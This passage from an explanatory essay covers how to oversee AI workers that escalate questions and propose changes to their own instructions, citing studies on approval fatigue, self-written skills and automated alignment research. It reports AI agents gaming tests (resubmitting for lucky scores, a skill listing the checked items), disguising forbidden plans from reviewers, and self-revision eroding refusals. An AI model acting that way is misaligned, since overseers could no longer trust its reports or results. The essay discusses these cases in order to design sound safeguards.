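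Many questions may have the same cause. If all 20 AI workers with British lists ask about the dates and each answer takes three minutes, answering them separately takes an hour. None of the workers knows that the others have asked, so the planner needs software or a person to group the questions. One answer can then cover every British list, including any that the AI workers finished without noticing the problem.

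People must also answer carefully, and the best recent evidence suggests they often don't. Claude Code used to ask users for permission before many commands, and users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone proves little, because most of the commands were probably harmless. But Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

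Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most of the requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly. The testers were also in a test environment, where they had little at stake. Even so, the decline during a session suggests that a few people assigned to answer questions all day may do worse as the day goes on.

Asking a person to check an AI worker's answer can waste money if the person checks carelessly. Suppose each question costs $5, 30% of the answers that AI workers escalate are wrong, and each error costs $40. A person who catches every error saves an average of $12 per question, but one who catches only 13.6% saves $1.63. The person has to catch at least 42% of the errors for the question to pay for itself.

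Users were much more critical when Claude Code showed them a plan for the whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. A plan gives them more to judge and comes up less often. A planner could aim for the same effect by allowing fewer questions and requiring the AI worker to state in each one what it found, where it found it and what it proposes to do. For example, the AI worker could report that the date in row 212 is 25/04/2026 and propose reading all of that supplier's dates with the day first. Unlike a request to approve the list, this gives the person something to check.

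The planner can test the people who answer by mixing a few questions with a known wrong proposal into the real ones, much as a visitor can test a factory by putting a wrong part in a bin. The results will show how many errors people catch and whether they catch fewer by the afternoon.

The planner also has to decide what happens when nobody answers. At Toyota, the line stops if the team leader doesn't come. If an AI worker instead goes ahead with its best guess after a minute, more guesses get through as people get busier, and the planner may see only a short queue. Holding the doubtful rows until someone answers keeps the overload visible.

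## Letting AI workers propose changes to the process

Toyota says that "only humans can implement kaizen", no matter how good machines, robots and IT become. Meanwhile, several research groups have built AI systems that rewrite their own instructions, tools or research methods, and some of these systems work better afterwards.

Taken literally, Toyota's claim is easy to test. One convincing case of an AI system improving its own way of working would refute it. The system would have to do better on tasks it hadn't used in writing the change, without doing worse at anything else that matters. To defend the claim, somebody would have to show that machine-written changes fail even when they get a fair trial. Toyota could also make a weaker claim, that people must still decide what counts as better. An AI system would refute that if it improved work for which nobody had given it a score to raise.

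### Meeting every fault for the first time

Suppose the wholesaler's suppliers now send new price lists every day, and each AI worker gets one page. Some scanned pages have two columns of prices, one for a single item and one for a box of ten, and an AI worker copies the box price. A person corrects it, but the next day another AI worker gets a similar page with the same instruction and makes the same mistake. A clerk would have remembered the correction, but the AI worker has no way of knowing that the fault is common.

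The people who make the corrections do remember them, but each sees only part of the problem. If five people correct 280 pages a day between them, each may fix five box prices among 51 other small faults and not realise that the group fixes 25 box prices a day. At the car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied, most of what workers learned ended up in the equipment and procedures. Everything AI workers learn has to end up there, unless a developer retrains the model.

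### From a log entry to a new instruction

The planner can replace the missing memory with a written routine:

1. Every AI worker that stops, and every person who corrects a result, adds an entry to one shared log. It gives the type of subtask, the version of the instruction, the fault and the fix.
2. A program counts the faults by type of subtask and divides by the number of subtasks. If 1,000 scanned pages produced 100 faults and 9,000 spreadsheet pages produced 180, the scans are the worse problem (10% against 2%), although the spreadsheets have more entries.
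3. An AI worker gets the entries for scanned pages and the current instruction, and proposes one change: where a page has two prices, copy the price for a single item.
4. Other AI workers process a set of held-out pages, which nobody used in writing the proposal, once with the old instruction and once with the new.
5. A person or a fixed rule approves the change or rejects it.
6. The new instruction gets a version number, and the planner keeps the old one so that anyone can restore it.

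The log should also include rejected proposals, because an AI worker that has no record of them will make them again. The system in *WikiSkill* (2026) records each proposal with the exact edit, its trial score and whether it was accepted. *SkillOpt* (2026) describes a similar list of failed edits, which the model is shown before it proposes its next edit.

Proposals should be small. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a model that rewrote its whole set of notes after each task. At one step the notes shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model scored without notes. The paper's own method, ACE, keeps the notes as separate items, each with a count of how often it helped or misled. The model proposes additions and corrections to single items, and an ordinary program merges them.

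### Lucky changes

A trial is easier here than in a car plant in one respect, because AI workers can repeat the same task under the old and new instructions, while a plant can't build the same car twice. But AI workers vary from run to run, so a small trial will often favour a useless change. Suppose that on 100 held-out pages a change with no real effect turns about three failures into successes and about three successes into failures by chance. The new instruction will then score higher than the old one in about 42% of trials, so a planner who adopts every change that scores higher will adopt about four in ten of the useless ones.

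*SAGE* (2026) calls this the optimizer's curse. Its remedy is to compare the old and new results task by task, count a new failure more heavily than a repair, and adopt the change only if the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. On the 100 pages, requiring at least five more repairs than new failures would let through only 3% of the useless changes. But it would also reject about 90% of changes that lower the failure rate by two percentage points (three repairs and one new failure per 100 pages). Detecting an improvement of that size 80% of the time would take nearly 800 pages.

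Published trials are often much smaller. In *SkillCycle* (2026), two of ten proposed rule changes passed. One rejected change repaired three failures and caused six new ones. Another gained one success in one family of tasks and lost two in a different family, which is why the system also checks each affected family separately. One of the two accepted changes repaired seven failures and caused three. With ten changed results, a change that had no real effect would do at least this well about one time in six, so the improvement may have been luck.

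Changes can also conflict with each other. *GraphSkillAA* (2026) describes a system that first tries each change on the tasks it affects, then tries the ones that pass together. It groups connected edits so that it can undo them together. *KARMA* (2026), which concerns AI agents for advertising, describes a simpler safeguard in which the system copies its files before each edit and restores them unless the validation score rises by at least 0.01. A separate set of tasks is then used to check whether the accepted changes help with new work.

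### Instructions that nobody tried first

Software developers already give coding agents standing instructions, often in a file called AGENTS.md that the agent reads before it starts. More than 60,000 public projects have such a file, and several companies offer a command that has the agent write the file itself.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether the files help. They gave four agents 300 established repair tasks from popular projects and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had already written such a file. The agents tried the tasks with no file, with a model-written file and, for the new tasks, with the developers' file.

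Compared with having no file, model-written files lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5% on the established tasks and 2% on the new ones. Developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant, but developers' files did significantly better than model-written ones. Model-written files also made the work 20% to 23% more expensive.

The agents did use the files. They ran a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more code, which explains the cost. Files written by stronger models helped on one set of tasks and hurt on the other, so using a stronger model to write them doesn't solve the problem. Gloaguen and colleagues ran each agent only once per task and used only projects in Python, which models already know well.

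A smaller experiment suggests why the files made so little difference. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran two newer agents on up to 17 tasks, three times under each condition, and found no measurable effect on correctness. In the near misses that Khatri examined, the agent had made a mistake in design or programming that no fact in the file would have prevented. One project's file did seem to save time. It warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, and one of the agents then ran the full set less often and finished about 24% sooner. This was a finding from five tasks that Khatri noticed afterwards, so it is only suggestive, but it fits the box prices. An instruction is most useful when it supplies something the worker couldn't easily find out alone. (By Khatri's own estimate, reliably detecting a ten-point difference in correctness would take 120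 to 200 tasks.)

Written guidance can help much more in specialised work. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested "skills", which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can open when needed. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, skills written and selected by people raised the average success rate on 87 tasks from 33.9% to 50.5%. For a task on flood risk, the skill specified the statistical method that American hydrologists use, and success rose from 1.9% to 68.5%.

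Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills before starting. All three did worse than with no skills at all, by 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 percentage points. The records of selected runs contained several explanations:

- Agents often never opened the skill they had written.
- Writing could take over the run. One agent produced a correct file while preparing its skill, but left it in a temporary folder and never submitted it.
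- A wrong statement in a skill became an instruction. One skill declared that a scanned object's measurements were in millimetres, and both agents that used it reported a mass wrong by a factor of 1,000. (The benchmark's maintainers later changed that test to accept millimetres, but the agents had still followed the skill without checking.)

The clearest success for a self-written skill was close to cheating, because the agent wrote the skill inside the test environment and listed in it the items that the test would check. The held-out pages matter because a trial on the same tasks would have given that skill full marks.

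The exact loss is uncertain. It was only 1.3 points in an earlier version of the benchmark, described in the survey *SoK* (2026). The comparison also favours the human-written skills, because the maintainers rejected tasks on which those skills made no measurable difference but did not apply the same test to the agents' own skills.

### Instructions revised against results

In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 83 tasks from the same benchmark and added the missing trial. Their system starts from an almost empty skill. An agent studies the records of failed attempts, writes one or two new versions and runs them. A separate reviewer, which can't see the agent's reasoning, rejects versions that change nothing important or that the worker never opens. The agent can try up to four versions per skill.

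With GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, the success rates were:

| Skill | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Self-written, without a trial | 42.9% |
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by people | 56.4% |
| Written by the system, tried and reviewed | 60.7% |

The system had also revised its own procedure for improving skills, and without that revision it reached only 55.9%. Tao and colleagues attribute much of the difference to a stricter standard of evidence. The revised procedure counts a fault as fixed only when a new run makes progress on it, whereas before it was enough for the new instructions to mention the fault.

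This is strong evidence against the literal version of Toyota's claim, with some reservations. The system tailored each skill to one benchmark task, while people wrote theirs for a whole class of problems. Human-written skills also still did much better in cybersecurity (68.6% against 51.4%), natural science and finance.

Self-revision can also work without a trial before adoption. ACE adds items to its notes without first trying each one, but its model learns from the results of using them. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and computer apps, ACE raised the average score from 42.4% to 57.2% without access to correct answers, because the model got feedback on whether its code had run. With correct answers, the score was 59.4%. Labelling terms in financial documents provides no such feedback, because a wrong label causes no error message. When ACE revised its notes as it went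 along, accuracy on that task fell from 70.7% to 67.3% without correct answers and rose to 76.7% with them.

The results therefore differ mostly according to whether the instructions were based on reliable feedback about success or failure. AGENTS.md files and self-written skills were best guesses, put into use without that feedback. *SkillOpt* warns that "plausible textual diagnoses can still hurt". The type of work matters too, since even a good instruction adds little if it tells the agent something it already knows.

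### AI researchers with a shared forum

Improving research methods is harder than improving a page of instructions. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study involving Anthropic, had AI systems research ways to train ten common faults out of small models. The faults included agreeing with a user's false belief and stating something false under pressure.

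Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. In every round, a copy proposed a training method, wrote it up, trained the model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate evaluator. The evaluator rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. On all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a test the copies had never seen.

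For seven of the faults, 28 experienced people each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea every time, after an average of 6.4 hours. As Chen and colleagues point out, the comparison was uneven. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the AI score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so included some luck.

Much like AI workers, these researchers began each session with no memory of earlier ones. In each round, they had a file of their own past attempts and a forum where all five posted their results. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in a test on one fault, the researchers closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 23.3%. Each figure comes from a single run, but this is the most direct evidence here that a shared log is worth having.

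They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the researcher resubmitted the same method to try for a better score by chance. A planner can prevent this by allowing one trial per proposal or by averaging repeated trials.

People had still chosen the faults, the tests and the rules. The study refutes the claim that machines can't improve a method, but it didn't test whether they can decide what a better model would be. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research on tasks that are hard to judge could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AI systems notice.

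The same problem can arise with price lists. Suppose the planner takes the answer key for the held-out pages from last month's catalogue, which was made when every AI worker was reading British dates with the month first. A proposal to read the day first would fail the trial because its dates wouldn't match the key's wrong ones.

### What a change is worth

Suppose the change for box prices cuts the failure rate on each day's 1,000 scanned pages from 10% to 8%. That avoids 20 failures a day, which saves $800 if each failure costs $40. A person needs an hour to review the change, at a cost of $60, so the review pays for itself on the first day.

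Suppose the 9,000 spreadsheet pages use the same instruction, and the change makes another 0.22% of them fail. That adds 20 failures and cancels the whole gain. A trial on 500 spreadsheet pages would produce about one extra failure, which nobody could distinguish from chance. Putting the new sentence only in the instruction for scanned pages is safer than relying on the trial to detect such a small effect.

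The value of a review depends mainly on the harm it might prevent. Suppose one change in ten that passes its trial causes 50 extra failures a day, and that it takes five days for someone to notice. Each harmful change then costs $10,000, or an average of $1,000 per change adopted:

| Arrangement | Average cost of harm per change | Share of harmful changes a $60 review must catch |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices after five days | $1,000 | 6% |
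| A program restores the old version after one day | $200 | 30% |

Waiting for review also costs money. If the change for box prices waits three days for review, the wholesaler loses $2,400 to failures it could have avoided, which is more than the average harm in either row.

### Who should approve

Some changes need a person's decision however well they do in the trial:

- changes to a test, or to the range of results it accepts
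- changes to when an AI worker escalates
- access to more data, tools or money
- changes to the log, the trial or the approval rules

A trial isn't a fair test of these changes because they alter what it measures or how much harm a mistake could do. For example, an instruction to stop asking about unclear dates would reduce interruptions and might increase the number of finished pages, but more wrong dates would go into the catalogue. Tao and colleagues kept the scoring out of their system's reach for this reason. They also recommended that people review what the finished skills do before using them.

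The main reason to adopt other changes automatically is to save time. AI workers could produce dozens of proposals a day, and people who approve things all day become careless, as the Claude Code testers did with dangerous commands. A trial on 800 pages also provides more evidence than a reviewer gets from reading one sentence about box prices. If the change affects one type of subtask and the planner can undo it in a minute, a mistake does little harm.

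The case against is that a trial measures only what somebody thought to include. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes an AI agent that revised its memory while solving ordinary programming problems. It then refused 11.9% of requests for harmful code in a test, down from 46.3%. When the agent revised its workflow instead, its refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The model, Qwen2.5-72B, is old, and newer models may be less affected. But a planner who looked only at the programming scores would have had no reason to reject either revision.

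It can also be hard to tell which changes loosen a check. "If the total doesn't match, use the supplier's total" looks like a clarification and leaves the test program untouched, but an AI worker that follows it would be forcing the test to pass. In eight of the cheating cases Chen and colleagues confirmed, the AI researcher tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Whoever sorts the proposals should therefore read the edit and ignore the proposer's description of it.

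A model can do some of this reading. *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026) describes a reviewer that compares the old and new instructions and looks for rules that the edit has deleted, weakened or contradicted. This may catch a lost safeguard that the trial pages didn't test, but it doesn't show that the new instruction works. The planner could send a person anything the reviewer marks as uncertain.

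Automatic adoption seems reasonable for the remaining changes if the trial also includes pages where the AI worker should refuse or escalate. The new version could start on a tenth of the pages, with a program that restores the old version if failures rise. On 100 scanned pages a day, that program would soon detect a jump in the failure rate from 10% to 30%, but it could take months to detect a rise to 12%. Somebody should therefore still review the accepted changes together every week or so, because ten small edits can add up to an instruction that nobody would have approved.
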